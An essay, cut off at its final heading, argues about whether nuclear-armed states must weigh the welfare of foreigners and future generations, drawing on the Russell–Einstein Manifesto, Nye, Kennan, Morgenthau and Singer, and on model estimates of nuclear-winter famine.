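# Whose welfare counts when a decision could destroy humanity: the nation or everyone

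## The argument for counting everyone

A government with nuclear weapons can raise or lower the chance of a war that destroys humanity through how many warheads it keeps, what it threatens to do with them and how it behaves in a crisis. Philosophers and officials disagree about whose losses it must count when it makes these decisions. On one view, it answers to its own citizens and should ask what the decision means for them. On another, it must also count foreigners, including third parties (people in countries outside the conflict who may suffer from it), and future generations, whose existence or welfare depends on what is done now. The dispute belongs to nuclear ethics, which Doyle (2010), in *Reviving Nuclear Ethics*, places at the intersection of security studies, international relations and applied ethics. It also draws on a much older debate in moral philosophy about when people may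 favour their own.

### Terms

*Moral scope* is the set of people whose gains and losses a decision-maker must count. When the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in 1954, radioactive dust fell on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and made them sick. If the American government's moral scope was everyone, their sickness was a harm to be counted in the decision to test, but if it was only the American people, the sickness mattered only for the diplomatic trouble it caused.

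*Impartiality* means giving equal weight to equal interests, whoever has them. In *What Is a Moral Foreign Policy?*, the political scientist Joseph Nye (2019) recalls that he used to ask his students to imagine being a good swimmer and seeing a child drowning. Would it matter whether she called for help in their language or a foreign one? Most said it would not, and to that extent they were impartial. He then asked them to imagine that two children were drowning, one of them their own, and that they could reach only one. Most said it would then matter whose child it was. *National partiality* is the same preference at the scale of a country, where the interests of one's own citizens get more weight than those of foreigners. A government practises it when it flies its own nationals out of a war zone first and offers foreigners any remaining seats.

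Impartiality does not require treating everyone the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) explains this using the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between equal treatment and treatment as an equal. A health ministry that sends iodine tablets only to the towns downwind of a reactor fire treats people differently but favours nobody.

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Some definitions include only extinction, such as the one the US Congress used in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, quoted by Pielke (2024) in *Global Existential Risks*. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) argues that extinction is too narrow a test, since other outcomes could be about as bad. One of her examples is an all-out nuclear war that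 leaves a small population living at subsistence level, after which advanced civilisation never re-emerges.

A *global catastrophe* is a disaster that kills a large share of humanity but from which humanity can recover. A war that killed two billion people would be one if the survivors' descendants rebuilt what it had destroyed. There is no agreed minimum for the share killed. In the review *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh reports one proposed threshold of 10 million deaths and another of a tenth of the world's population. The influenza of 1918, which killed between 1 and 5 per cent of humanity, meets the first threshold but not the second.

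Whether a disaster was a global catastrophe or an existential one depends on what happens in the centuries afterwards, not just on the number of deaths, and the survivors would not live to see those centuries. Greaves makes this point about a worldwide dictatorship, whose first subjects could not be certain that it was permanent. It also applies to the survivors of a war.

### Nuclear deterrence

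Nuclear deterrence means trying to prevent an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. If two hostile states both have nuclear weapons, one might be tempted to destroy the other's weapons in a surprise attack before they can be launched. To remove that temptation, the other state keeps some of its weapons where a surprise attack cannot reach them, mainly in submarines, which remain very hard to find. The first state then has no reason to attack, because it knows that however well its strike goes, the surviving weapons can destroy its cities. When both states can retaliate this way, strategists call the situation mutual assured destruction.

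Nye thinks nuclear deterrence has helped to produce the longest period without war between great powers in four centuries. But it has an unresolved fault, which he calls the usability paradox in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*. A threat deters only if someone might carry it out, by decision or by accident. Increasing that likelihood raises the chance of the war the threat was meant to prevent, but if the likelihood is very small, the weapons do less to discourage conventional wars. Nine states now face this trade-off. By ÓhÉigeartaigh's figures, they held about 12,500 warheads in 2023, and the United States and Russia owned nearly nine in ten of them. A state that relies on deterrence accepts a continuing risk in return for protection, and its moral scope determines whose risk and whose protection it counts.

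### The Russell–Einstein Manifesto

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell raised this question with a mass audience on 23 December 1954, in a BBC radio talk called "Man's Peril". McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*, an account based on Russell's papers, recalls that he had defended the western governments' Cold War policies in the late 1940s, which made him an unlikely person to raise it. In the talk he suggested that neutral states set up an inquiry into the effects of nuclear war. He soon came to prefer a short declaration, signed by eminent scientists of different nationalities and opposed politics, and worded so that neither side could dismiss it as the other's propaganda. Albert Einstein signed it in the last days of his life. Russell released it in London on 9 July 1955 with eleven signatures, nine of them from Nobel laureates.

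*The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) declared that its signatories were speaking "not as members of this or that nation, continent or creed" but as human beings. It asked readers to put aside their feelings about communism and think of themselves, for the moment, only as members of a biological species whose disappearance nobody could want. It made this appeal because weapons had changed. A bomb 2,500 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima was now possible, and the Bikini test had shown that radioactive dust could travel far beyond the target. The manifesto said the world might recover within a few centuries if a war exterminated everybody in London, New York and Moscow, but warned that a war with many hydrogen bombs might cause universal death. It thus distinguished a recoverable disaster from what would, decades later, be called an existential one.

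Much of the Manifesto, though, is an appeal to self-interest. The signatories complained that the word "mankind" feels vague, and told readers that the danger was to themselves, their children and their grandchildren. "All, equally, are in peril," they wrote. If so, American and Soviet patriots who care only about their own countries have as strong a reason to prevent the war as people who care about everyone. The signatories did not address the harder case of a policy that makes one nation safer or freer on balance but slightly increases the chance that everyone dies. A government that counts only its own citizens might accept such a policy where a government that counts everyone would refuse it. The Manifesto's best-known line, "Remember your humanity, and forget the rest", bears on that case, but it is an exhortation and gives a government no argument for putting humanity first when its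 citizens have appointed it to look after them.

### Nye and the French diplomat

While Nye was in charge of American policy against the spread of nuclear weapons under President Carter, he asked a French diplomat whether he ever thought about the moral side of the issues they had been discussing. The diplomat said he did not. Nye has told the story several times, and the diplomat's answer varies slightly. In *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, which Nye wrote in 2023 to revisit his 1986 book, the diplomat found ethical questions in international affairs too vague to handle, so he considered only the interests of France. In the 2019 version he was blunter: "I define good as what is good for the interests of France." Nye makes nearly the same comment each time, that the diplomat seemed unaware that this was itself a moral decision.

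The blunt version is a moral position because it contains a theory of what is good. The milder version is less obviously one. An official who gives up on ethics because it is vague still has to recommend something, though he may believe he has taken no side. If he weighs only French interests, his recommendation treats harm to a Belgian or a Pakistani as if it were nothing. Nye argued in an article for China Daily that ignoring the interests of others is itself a judgment.

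The diplomat could have compared himself to a barrister, who speaks for one client and leaves the other side to its own counsel. The American official John Bolton, whom Nye quotes, has described his job similarly, as an advocate for the United States and not a guardian of the world. This may be a good defence of national partiality, but it is a moral defence, because it rests on the claim that the world goes well enough, or that justice is done, when each official pleads for one country. The diplomat could also have said that ethics doesn't apply because states have no choice. With no world government to protect them, they must put survival first. Nye answers that most foreign policy has nothing to do with survival. That answer is weaker for nuclear weapons than for arms sales or trade, but even here governments have had real choices. In the Korean War, General MacArthur recommended nuclear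 weapons, and President Truman accepted a stalemate instead, which hurt him politically.

Nye is right that the diplomat had made a moral decision, though not necessarily a bad one. A narrow moral scope needs a justification as much as a wide one does, so the diplomat cannot avoid the argument by saying "I only look after France." Nye holds that a duty to rescue foreigners can coexist with a preference for protecting fellow citizens, and that the hard part is deciding how far that preference may go.

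### The argument

The case for counting everyone has four premises.

1. Some decisions of one state change the chance that humanity is destroyed.
2. Most of those who would lose are foreigners or not yet born.
3. Their loss counts morally, wherever and whenever they live.
4. A state's duties to its own people do not permit it to leave that loss out.

Therefore a state must judge such decisions by their consequences for all people and for future generations.

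Premise 1 is a factual claim about chances, and "destroyed" covers both extinction and permanent collapse, so the premise can be true even if a nuclear war would not kill everyone. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks such a war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, even allowing for nuclear winter (in which smoke from burning cities darkens and cools the earth for a long time), but he adds that it would leave humanity much less able to cope with other threats. The premise also does not favour any policy. Disarming changes the chance of destruction too, and people who believe that deterrence keeps the peace can accept premise 1 as readily as people who want to abolish nuclear weapons.

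Premise 2 is true of people now alive, since even the most populous country has less than a fifth of the world's population. It is less clear for the unborn, because they will never exist if humanity ends, and it is not obvious that a person who never exists has lost anything. Premise 3 introduces a value judgment, which combines a claim about place with a claim about time. A reader may accept that a living foreigner's death matters but doubt that the absence of people in the year 2500 does.

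Defenders of national priority will attack premise 4 first. A father can agree that other people's children matter and still think that his job is to feed his own, and a government may say the same of its citizens. But the premise allows a state to care more about its own citizens, as long as it does not leave out the loss of outsiders. The conclusion is also limited, since a government could accept it and still hold that some acts, such as deliberately killing civilians, are wrong whatever their consequences. Nye, who accepts deterrence only on certain conditions, could accept the conclusion as well.

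### Counting, counting equally and having a say

People who argue about whose welfare counts often confuse the claims that everyone counts, that everyone counts equally, and that everyone must have a say. To distinguish them, suppose a government gives each of its own citizens a weight of 1 when it adds up gains and losses, and each living foreigner a weight of *w*. The French diplomat's position is *w* = 0.

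To say that everyone counts means only that *w* is greater than 0. With *w* = 1/10, a government would let one citizen suffer a loss if this spared more than ten foreigners the same loss. Foreigners would still count, though the government would strongly favor its own citizens. But a positive weight can also be too small to matter. If *w* were one billionth, the world's eight billion people would together count for as much as eight citizens, and they would never change a real decision. Premise 4 must therefore mean that the loss of outsiders has enough weight to change what the government does. The unborn would need their own weight, which might differ from *w*.

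If everyone counts equally, *w* = 1. Jeremy Bentham's formula was that each should count for one and none for more than one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cosmopolitanism* (2002) separates "strict" from "moderate" cosmopolitans roughly on this point. Strict cosmopolitans recognise no extra duty to help compatriots that could compete with the duty to help people anywhere. Moderate ones accept the worldwide duty and add special duties to fellow citizens. Full equality can itself mean two things. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that one person's good matters no more than another's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", and also that a rational being must therefore aim at the good of all. Thomas Nagel accepts the first claim but questions whether it should determine what a particular person, with a particular life, has reason to do. The four premises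 require neither of Sidgwick's principles, and a moderate cosmopolitan can accept all four premises.

The claim that everyone must have a say is about who takes part in the decision, so no value of *w* captures it. An emperor could weigh every human being equally without consulting any of them, while a world assembly could give everyone a say even if each delegate considered only his own country, setting *w* at 0. Frédéric Joliot-Curie, the French physicist who signed the Manifesto, evidently saw the difference. The text called for limits on national sovereignty, and he attached a note asking that all should agree to these limits and that the limits should serve the interests of all. A treaty, or the kind of global democracy that some political cosmopolitans propose, could in principle meet both demands for people alive now. People who would be born in 2150 can be counted in a decision made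 this year, but they cannot vote on it, and at most someone now alive could claim to speak for them.

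## Who would be harmed by a nuclear war

The explosions in a nuclear war would mostly kill people in the states that fought it. Many of the dead would be foreigners to any one government, but they would be its enemies or allies, and it might argue that its enemies had brought the danger on themselves. It could not say that about a family in Peru or Kenya. Whether such a family would suffer at all depends mainly on what happens to the smoke from the fires.

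### From burning cities to famine

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, traces the effects of nuclear war from the explosion to the food supply. The flash sets fire to materials kilometres away, and the blast wave wrecks buildings and starts more fires. If there is enough to burn and the weather allows it, the fires merge into a firestorm, and its column of hot air carries soot upwards.

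How long soot stays in the air depends on how high it rises. In the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, rain and settling remove it within days or weeks. In the stratosphere, the layer above, soot can stay for years because there is no rain to wash it out and the air, which gets warmer with height, mixes very little vertically. The soot absorbs sunlight, which heats the air around it and lifts it higher, and winds spread it around the world. Less sunlight then reaches the ground, so the ground cools and rainfall declines.

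Where a nuclear war cools the climate, crops ripen late or not at all. Countries that normally export grain keep it, and countries that depend on imports run short even if no bomb fell within thousands of kilometres of them. Scientists have called this cooling "nuclear winter" since the early 1980s, though the smaller wars they now study might cool the earth by only a degree or two.

### How many would starve

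ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a widely used estimate of the famine, which Lili Xia of Rutgers University and colleagues published in *Nature Food* in 2022. They ran a climate model with six amounts of soot, taken from earlier studies of possible wars, and used the resulting temperatures, sunlight and rainfall to model four major crops and sea fishing. Five of the wars were between India and Pakistan. In the sixth, the United States and its allies fought Russia, with attacks on seven countries: the United States, Russia, China, Japan, Germany, France and the United Kingdom.

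| War | Weapons | Soot (million tonnes) | Killed by the explosions (millions) | Without food after two years (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 | 255 |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 | 926 |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 50 kilotons | 27 | 97 | 1,426 |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 | 2,081 |
| India–Pakistan | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 | 2,512 |
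| United States and allies–Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 | 5,341 |

A nuclear war that put 5 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere would cool the world's cropland by up to 1.5°C, and crops would yield 7 per cent fewer calories over the first five years. That drop would be larger than any since UN records began in 1961. With 150 million tonnes of soot, cropland would cool by up to 14.8°C, and crops would yield about 90 per cent fewer calories three to four years after the war.

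The last column depends on several assumptions about what people do. Xia and colleagues assumed that stored food runs out in the first year, that international trade in food stops, and that people eat half of the grain that now goes to animals. They also assumed that each country feeds as many of its people as it can at 1,911 calories a day and gives the rest nothing. The column counts the people who get nothing, out of a world population of 6.7 billion in 2010.

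The assumption about trade matters most in the smallest war. In the model, if trade had stopped in 2010, with no war and normal harvests, about 5 per cent of the world's people, or roughly 350 million, would have gone without food. That is more than the 255 million in the first row, where people have the extra animal feed to eat. If countries shared food equally, wasted none of it and people ate all the crops now fed to animals, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. Xia and colleagues do not expect countries to share like this. The war would have caused the shortage that made exporters close their borders, even if a belligerent blamed the famine on them.

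These results come from models, and Xia and colleagues left out measures that could reduce the famine, such as switching to hardier crops or producing foods like seaweed that need little light or warmth. Other researchers have studied such measures. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* (2023), for example, considers how New Zealand could feed itself without trade. But Xia and colleagues also left out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination and damage to crops from ultraviolet light, all of which would make the famine worse.

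### Inside and outside the warring countries

About 2.1 billion people lived in the seven target countries in 2010. Even if all of them starved, about 3.2 billion of the 5.3 billion people without food in the last row would live elsewhere. At least three in five of the famine's victims would therefore live in countries that no weapon had hit. A few of those countries, such as Canada, would be allies of a belligerent, but most would have no part in the war.

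The same calculation for the largest war between India and Pakistan leaves at least 1.1 billion victims outside the two countries, which had a combined population of about 1.4 billion. The share of victims outside them must be higher in the model, because the cooling is worst in the middle and high latitudes of the northern hemisphere. In the second year after that war, the food available falls by 18 per cent in India and 16 per cent in Pakistan, but by 79 per cent in the United States, 82 per cent in China and 89 per cent in Russia. These food losses exclude the effects of destruction in the warring countries, where the explosions would have killed 164 million people.

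The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2023), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, draws the same conclusion about where most of the victims would be. It adds that states' nuclear policies do not reflect this.

Some of the harm would fall on the attacker. In the 1980s the astronomer Carl Sagan argued that even a successful first strike on the Soviet bloc might ruin the United States by disrupting the climate. Later scientists called this self-assured destruction. If he was right, an American government that cared only about Americans would still have a strong reason not to launch a large strike. That reason would be weaker for India and Pakistan, because in the model their harvests fall much less than those of countries further north.

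### The dispute about soot

Xia and colleagues assumed that soot was already in the stratosphere, so their study cannot show that a war would put it there. Most of the scientific disagreement is about this earlier stage.

Nobody knows how much of a modern city would burn. The National Academies review says historical city fires might be poor guides, because building materials and fire safety have changed. A blast wave can blow out flames, but it can also leave smouldering rubble that later grows into a large fire. Researchers know little about how rubble burns, or whether any firefighters could still work. How much burns also depends on how many weapons the belligerents use and where they aim them. Some earlier studies assumed states would fire their entire arsenals, while the review judged about half more likely. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, less than half the number in Xia and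 colleagues' largest war. Halving the warheads would not necessarily halve the soot, though, because a city has much more to burn than a missile silo in a wheat field.

How much soot would rise, and how long it would stay, is also uncertain. Fire models are poor at predicting how high smoke will rise, and the committee called the removal of particles by rain "a major unknown". Large forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 sent smoke into the stratosphere, where sunlight heated it and lifted it further, as the nuclear winter models predict. Xia and colleagues take some confidence from this. But those fires produced at most 0.02 million tonnes of soot, and even the smallest war in the table involves 250 times that amount. The fires are good evidence of how soot behaves in the stratosphere, but they are weak evidence of how much a burning city would send there.

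The main dissent comes from Jon Reisner and colleagues at the Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that their 2018 simulation of a regional nuclear war predicted less soot, less spread and a milder outcome. Three of the scientists whose work they challenged published a reply the following year. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2023), which does research for the US military, was cautious. It wrote that soot could reach the stratosphere "under the right circumstances", and that the few scientists who still study nuclear winter are completely convinced of it.

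In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, the historian Andrew Ross (2025) points out that scientists at universities and civilian agencies generally find that nuclear war would cause severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories generally doubt it. Ross sides with the university scientists and thinks the laboratories have an interest in keeping a first strike thinkable. This is a good reason to check the laboratories' fire models closely, but opponents of nuclear weapons also have an interest in the answer, and neither side's interest shows how high the smoke would rise.

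The National Academies committee did not decide which of the competing studies was right. It ran no models of its own, left out radioactive fallout because its instructions excluded it, and recommended that research groups run their models on the same inputs and compare the results. According to Ross, the published studies largely agree that if a lot of soot reached the upper atmosphere, the whole world would cool substantially.

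The United Nations is also examining the question, for the first time since 1988. The General Assembly created a scientific panel in December 2024. China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote for it, and the United States abstained. New India Abroad's *Indian-origin scientist joins UN panel to assess nuclear war impact* names Manvendra Dubey of Los Alamos as one of the panel's 21 members. Los Alamos is the sceptics' main institution, and Ross criticises Dubey's remarks to the National Academies committee. The panel held a consultation in New York in April 2026. Speakers there relied on existing research and discussed which disciplines the panel should draw on, according to Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026). The panel then scheduled a working session in Geneva for September 2026. *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from the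 UN disarmament office (UNODA), gives 2027 as the date for the panel's report.

### Billions of deaths and extinction

In the worst scenario in the table, four-fifths of humanity has no food. About 1.4 billion people, more than were alive in 1800, still have food.

Most specialists who have considered the question think a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Johannes Kattan (2022), in *Extinction risks and resilience*, notes that nuclear winter modelers do not predict extinction and that some expressly deny it. He gives several reasons. South America, Africa and Australia might escape direct attack. The southern hemisphere and coastal regions would cool less, in some places by only 2 or 3°C, and people there could still fish, herd animals and bring in part of the harvest. In the largest war that Xia and colleagues simulated, Australia still has enough food because its wheat survives,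 although refugees would probably arrive in large numbers. Fallout is also unlikely to kill everyone. By 1971, above-ground tests had released about 500,000 kilotons of explosive energy, compared with roughly 700,000 in the active American arsenal of 2018. The tests did serious harm nearby, but radiation exposure worldwide stayed far below the natural background.

Tomonaga, a survivor of the atomic bombings and deputy chair of the UN panel, told reporters that the panel hoped to show that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race" (Nation Thailand, *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair*). He said this before the panel had done its work, and the published models do not support the claim. In surveys of the Russian public between 2015 and 2018, at least three-quarters of respondents also thought a nuclear war with NATO would end in extinction.

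Numbers for the chance of extinction are guesses. The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe through nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 over the next hundred years. His figure includes permanent collapse as well as extinction, and it already allows for the possibility that no war happens. Dividing it by the chance of a war gives the chance that a war, if it happened, would cause such a catastrophe. Kattan quotes the president of NTI as putting the chance of a war at 0.5 per cent a year, or about 39 per cent over a century. Together the two guesses imply that a nuclear war would have about a 1 in 400 chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and a smaller chance of causing extinction. Neither source proposed this figure, and someone who agrees with Ord's total but thinks war less likely would get a higher one.

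Permanent collapse is harder to assess than extinction. Climate models can estimate how much wheat would grow in the second year after a war, but not whether society would recover generations later. Kattan thinks a worldwide breakdown of social order is much more plausible than extinction, but a breakdown is existential only if humanity never recovers. In support of premise 1, it is reasonable to say that the chance of an existential catastrophe is small, that nobody has shown it to be zero, and that states can change it through the number of weapons they keep and whether they aim them at cities.

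### Which harms the argument requires

Much of the case for a wide moral scope would hold even if there were no risk of extinction. Suppose premise 1 said only that some of one state's decisions change the chance that billions of people die. Most of those people would still be foreigners, and a defender of national priority would still have to explain why a government may leave them out. The Carnegie Endowment (2020), an American foreign policy institute, argues for nuclear restraint in this way, appealing to the well-being of people in countries outside the war as well as those fighting it. This version of the argument depends on the effects of soot. If Reisner and colleagues are right, outsiders would suffer mainly from lost trade and from fallout, and a larger share of the dead would be in the belligerent countries. But a government would have to count a serious chance of killing a billion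 bystanders, even if the effects of soot are uncertain.

Premise 1 as it stands requires extinction or permanent collapse, as does any claim that the end of humanity is worse than the deaths of the people alive at the time. Whether either happens also matters for people not yet born, though a war could harm them in other ways.

The political scientist Matthew Rendall argues in *Nuclear Deterrence* (2021) that most of the damage from a major nuclear war would fall on third parties, including people in neutral countries, animals and, as the largest group, future generations. In *Nuclear Weapons and Intergenerational Exploitation* (2007), he called the American and Russian arsenals, not those of "rogue states", the greatest threat to the planet.

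Xia and colleagues' results support the claim about people in neutral countries, provided that enough soot rises and trade breaks down. The claim about future generations rests on further assumptions, which Rendall sets out in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* (2022). He assumes that humanity does not die out from some other cause, so that the great majority of people and animals who will ever live come after the war. He also assumes that the war could impoverish the living world for the rest of history. If both assumptions are true, and losses to different people can be added together, even a modest loss to each future person adds up to more than the losses of everyone alive at the time of the war.

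The assumption of permanent damage is the weakest. Rendall cites a 1983 paper for it, from a time when arsenals were several times larger than today's and the first nuclear winter studies predicted deeper cold than most later ones. In Xia and colleagues' simulations, the worst of the cooling passes within about a decade. The National Academies committee raised the possibility of longer effects but attached no probability to them. Oceans could stay cold for decades after the smoke clears, and growing ice could reflect more sunlight and prolong the cold. If the climate recovers and the survivors rebuild, people born in 2300 might lose little from the war, and most of its victims would be people alive when it began.

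## What a government owes its own citizens first

Premise 4 is that a state's duties to its own people do not permit it to ignore what everyone else would lose. Someone who rejects this premise might appeal to the task a government has accepted, to what fellow citizens owe one another, or to what happens to states that put others first.

### The government as an agent

George Kennan, the American diplomat who had shaped the policy of containing the Soviet Union, argued in *Morality and Foreign Policy* (1985) that a government's main obligation is to the interests of the society it represents. "Government is an agent, not a principal," he wrote, and it has no more business acting as that society's conscience than a lawyer has acting as a client's. By interests he meant military security, the integrity of political life and the well-being of the people. Kennan thought these interests were neither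 good nor bad, and that a government needs no moral justification for pursuing them because they come with having a state and anyone who takes office accepts them.

This is a better argument than the French diplomat's remark that good is whatever is good for France. An official who agrees with Kennan can admit that a flood in Bangladesh is as bad as a flood in Louisiana, and can send his own money to Bangladesh. But public money is not his to give. If he spends it to satisfy his conscience, he is like a trustee who betrays a child by donating the child's inheritance to charity, even an excellent one.

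However, an agent cannot have more rights than the person who appointed him. A client may not have a witness killed, and hiring a lawyer to arrange it does not change that. Similarly, if citizens may not kill foreigners to make themselves a little safer, they cannot authorise a government to do it for them. Kennan's argument explains why officials should be careful about sacrificing their citizens' interests to help others, but it does not settle the disputed question of what the citizens themselves may do to outsiders.

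Kennan himself also limited the argument, saying a government was immune from moral reproach only if its idea of national security was "reasonably, not extravagantly, conceived". In a nuclear age, he thought, security can only be relative, because it depends on rivals' intentions as well as their weapons. A government that will not grant other countries' security the same legitimacy as its own loses its immunity. Foreigners' interests therefore have some standing even in his account of ordinary foreign policy.

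Near the end of the article, Kennan named two "supreme dangers", a major war between industrial powers and the ruin of the natural environment, and wanted governments to give priority to averting them. His first reason was national interest. Short of nuclear war, he wrote, the worst the Soviet Union could do to Americans would be a far smaller tragedy than either. He also suggested a moral reason, that it was a kind of sacrilege to put the earth at stake for "the comforts, the fears and the national rivalries of a single generation". He thought Americans, as a nation, should be the guardians of the earth and of mankind. Kennan therefore does not support Bolton on this point, since Bolton did not see himself as a guardian of the world.

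Kennan expected readers to object that this was religion. He replied that all morality rests on some religious faith, a claim many secular readers will not accept. His moral reason also differs from premise 3, because he appeals to the uniqueness of the earth and of human beings and does not mention what a Kenyan or a Peruvian would lose. Still, he did not think a government's duty as an agent was the only consideration when the decision could destroy civilisation.

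### What citizens owe one another

The case for special obligations to citizens starts from the ordinary belief that people owe more to some than to others because of a relationship, a promise or a history of cooperation. Citizens pay for one another's hospitals, sit on one another's juries and sometimes fight in one another's defence. A Norwegian who has paid Norwegian taxes for forty years has a claim on the Norwegian pension system that a Chilean does not have. The state also taxes, jails and conscripts its citizens, and it owes them something in return, above all protection. On this view, a government that favours its own citizens is meeting an obligation to them.

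Past contributions do not quite explain why a government would owe more to its citizens than to foreigners, because a newborn citizen has contributed nothing and a foreign worker may have paid taxes for years. Defenders can reply that the duty rests on membership, as it does in a family, which owes care to a baby who has contributed nothing. But they then need to show that a nation of 300 million strangers is enough like a family.

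Special obligations add to what a government owes its citizens without cancelling what it already owed other people. If I promise to drive a friend to the airport, I have a reason to spend my morning on her rather than on someone else, but I still may not run over a pedestrian to get her there on time. So special obligations are a good reason to give foreigners a weight of less than 1 when a government hands out benefits, but not to set that weight at 0.

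### States without a world government

Realists, a school of thinkers about international relations, worry instead that a state that gives up power for the good of humanity will become weaker than states that don't, and that they may eventually dominate or destroy it. No police force protects one state from another, and no state can be sure what the others intend. If the realists are right, even someone who cares equally about everyone should hesitate before asking her own government to put humanity first, because the governments that refused to could end up running the world.

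Hans Morgenthau, the German-born scholar whose *Politics Among Nations* (1948) became a standard text of the school, wrote that realism finds its way through world politics by "the concept of interest defined in terms of power", in words that Arms Control Wonk's *From Here to Eternity* (2018) quotes. Realism is at its most persuasive when a state would have to make itself vulnerable for the sake of others. But a government can reduce the danger to others without becoming easier to attack, for example by aiming fewer warheads at cities when it already has more than it needs to deter. Realism does not explain why it should ignore the people it could spare at no cost to its security. (Whether a threat to the state's existence would change this is the question behind Michael Walzer's idea of a supreme emergency.)

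Bousquet (2024) recounts in *Nuclear existentialism* that Morgenthau supported the hydrogen bomb and the intercontinental missile in the 1950s, and wrote in 1956 that the United States should be ready to fight a limited atomic war. But in the following decade he argued that no nuclear war would stay limited. He came to believe that only a world government could remove the danger, which was hard to reconcile with his earlier view that power politics and war were permanent.

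Morgenthau's essay "Death in the Nuclear Age" appeared in the magazine *Commentary* in September 1961, while his views were changing. It described how people have made death bearable. Some have believed in an afterlife, but modern secular societies have mostly lost that belief. Others have chosen to die for a cause, or have expected later generations to remember them and what they made. Morgenthau thought that a nuclear war would take away these other consolations too. In Homer's *Iliad*, Achilles avenges Patroclus, and Priam mourns Hector. Morgenthau asked what their deaths would have meant if all of them had died at the same moment.

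Morgenthau's essay weakens one patriotic argument for accepting the risk of nuclear war. People who are willing to die for their country expect it to survive, with people in it who remember why they died. A war that destroyed the country and left no one to remember them would make their sacrifice pointless even by their own standards. The essay does not argue for impartiality, though, since Morgenthau was writing about what death means to the person who dies.

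Morgenthau's case for world government also began from self-interest. He wrote in 1962 that people had once longed for the unity of mankind for spiritual or humanitarian reasons, but that the desire for self-preservation now gave them a reason to seek it too. He thought this would require people to change their thinking gradually, which they could not do by an act of will. Because he did not show how to bring about a world government, a realist who shares his fear still needs a policy for the meantime.

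Neither Morgenthau's argument nor the Russell–Einstein Manifesto's appeal to self-interest gives a nation a reason to refuse a policy that makes it safer on balance but slightly raises the chance that everyone dies. Kennan's remark about sacrilege gives one, but only to readers who share the feeling behind it.

### The cosmopolitan reply

Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, a former Secretary-General of the United Nations, put the cosmopolitan challenge to the leading nuclear powers in a speech quoted in *Nuclear Weapons An Absolute Evil* (Avery, 2020): "by what right do they decide the fate of humanity?" He pointed out that their actions affect every man and woman, from Scandinavia to Latin America. His question is partly about who should have a say, but it also challenges Kennan's comparison of a government to a lawyer. A lawyer may think only of her client because the other side has a lawyer too,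 and because a judge will stop her if she goes too far. When a government decides whether to launch nuclear weapons, there is no judge, and nobody represents the people of other countries, such as Peru.

The philosopher Peter Singer made a more general case in *One World* (2002), where he asks whether a given kind of partiality can be justified from an impartial point of view. Parents' preference for their own children passes this test, since children generally do better when particular adults love them. Singer thinks preference for compatriots is much harder to justify, because people in rich countries could usually do far more good by helping poor people abroad.

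One can defend national partiality while accepting Singer's test. In 1988 the political philosopher Robert Goodin suggested that duties to compatriots are a way of sharing out duties we have to everyone. If every swimmer at a crowded beach tries to save someone who is drowning, they will get in each other's way, so it is better to appoint a lifeguard. States could be like lifeguards, each responsible for its own stretch of the beach. On this view, a government may concentrate on its own citizens because other governments are looking after theirs.

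Making each state responsible for its own citizens works well for schools and pensions, at least where every country has a government able to provide them, but it doesn't work for nuclear winter. Even a competent Peruvian government could do very little to stop smoke from a war in the northern hemisphere from darkening its sky. Only the states with the weapons can prevent that harm. If duties to compatriots are duties to humanity that states have divided among themselves, then the duty not to cause a worldwide famine must fall on the states that could cause one.

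### Vaccine and poison

Many people think a government may favour its own citizens, but not by killing foreigners. Two hypothetical cases show how important this limit is.

Suppose a disease will kill 1,000 of a country's citizens unless their government acts. In the first case, the government buys the last stock of a vaccine. Its citizens live, but 1,000 foreigners who would otherwise have bought the vaccine die. In the second case, there is no vaccine, and the mosquitoes that carry the disease breed in a marsh across the border. The government sprays the marsh with poison. Its citizens live, but the poison drifts over the neighbouring country's villages and kills 1,000 people.

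The numbers are the same in both cases, so a government that only adds up gains and losses, with a weight of 1 for each citizen and *w* for each foreigner, would have to treat the cases alike. If *w* is less than 1, it would both buy the vaccine and spray the marsh. With *w* = 1/10, it would spray the marsh even if the poison killed 9,000 villagers. I doubt many defenders of national partiality would accept this, though most would accept buying the vaccine.

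Most of them seem to think that a government may put its own citizens first when it decides whom to help, but must respect everyone when it decides whom to harm. No single value of *w* can express this view, because the government might give foreigners a tenth of the weight of citizens when it buys vaccines, and full weight, or even a veto, when it sprays poison. Parents make the same distinction when they pay for their own child's tutor but would not sabotage another child's exam.

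The line between harming people and failing to help them is not always clear. If the government got its vaccine by seizing a shipment that another country had already paid for, it would be doing both. Consequentialists such as Singer also deny that the difference matters in itself, because a villager dies whether the cause is poison or the lack of a vaccine. If they are right, either both cases are permissible or neither is. But allowing both would still not justify ignoring the villagers. Even with *w* = 1/10, the government would have to stop spraying once the poison was going to kill more than 10,000 of them.

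### Which case a nuclear posture resembles

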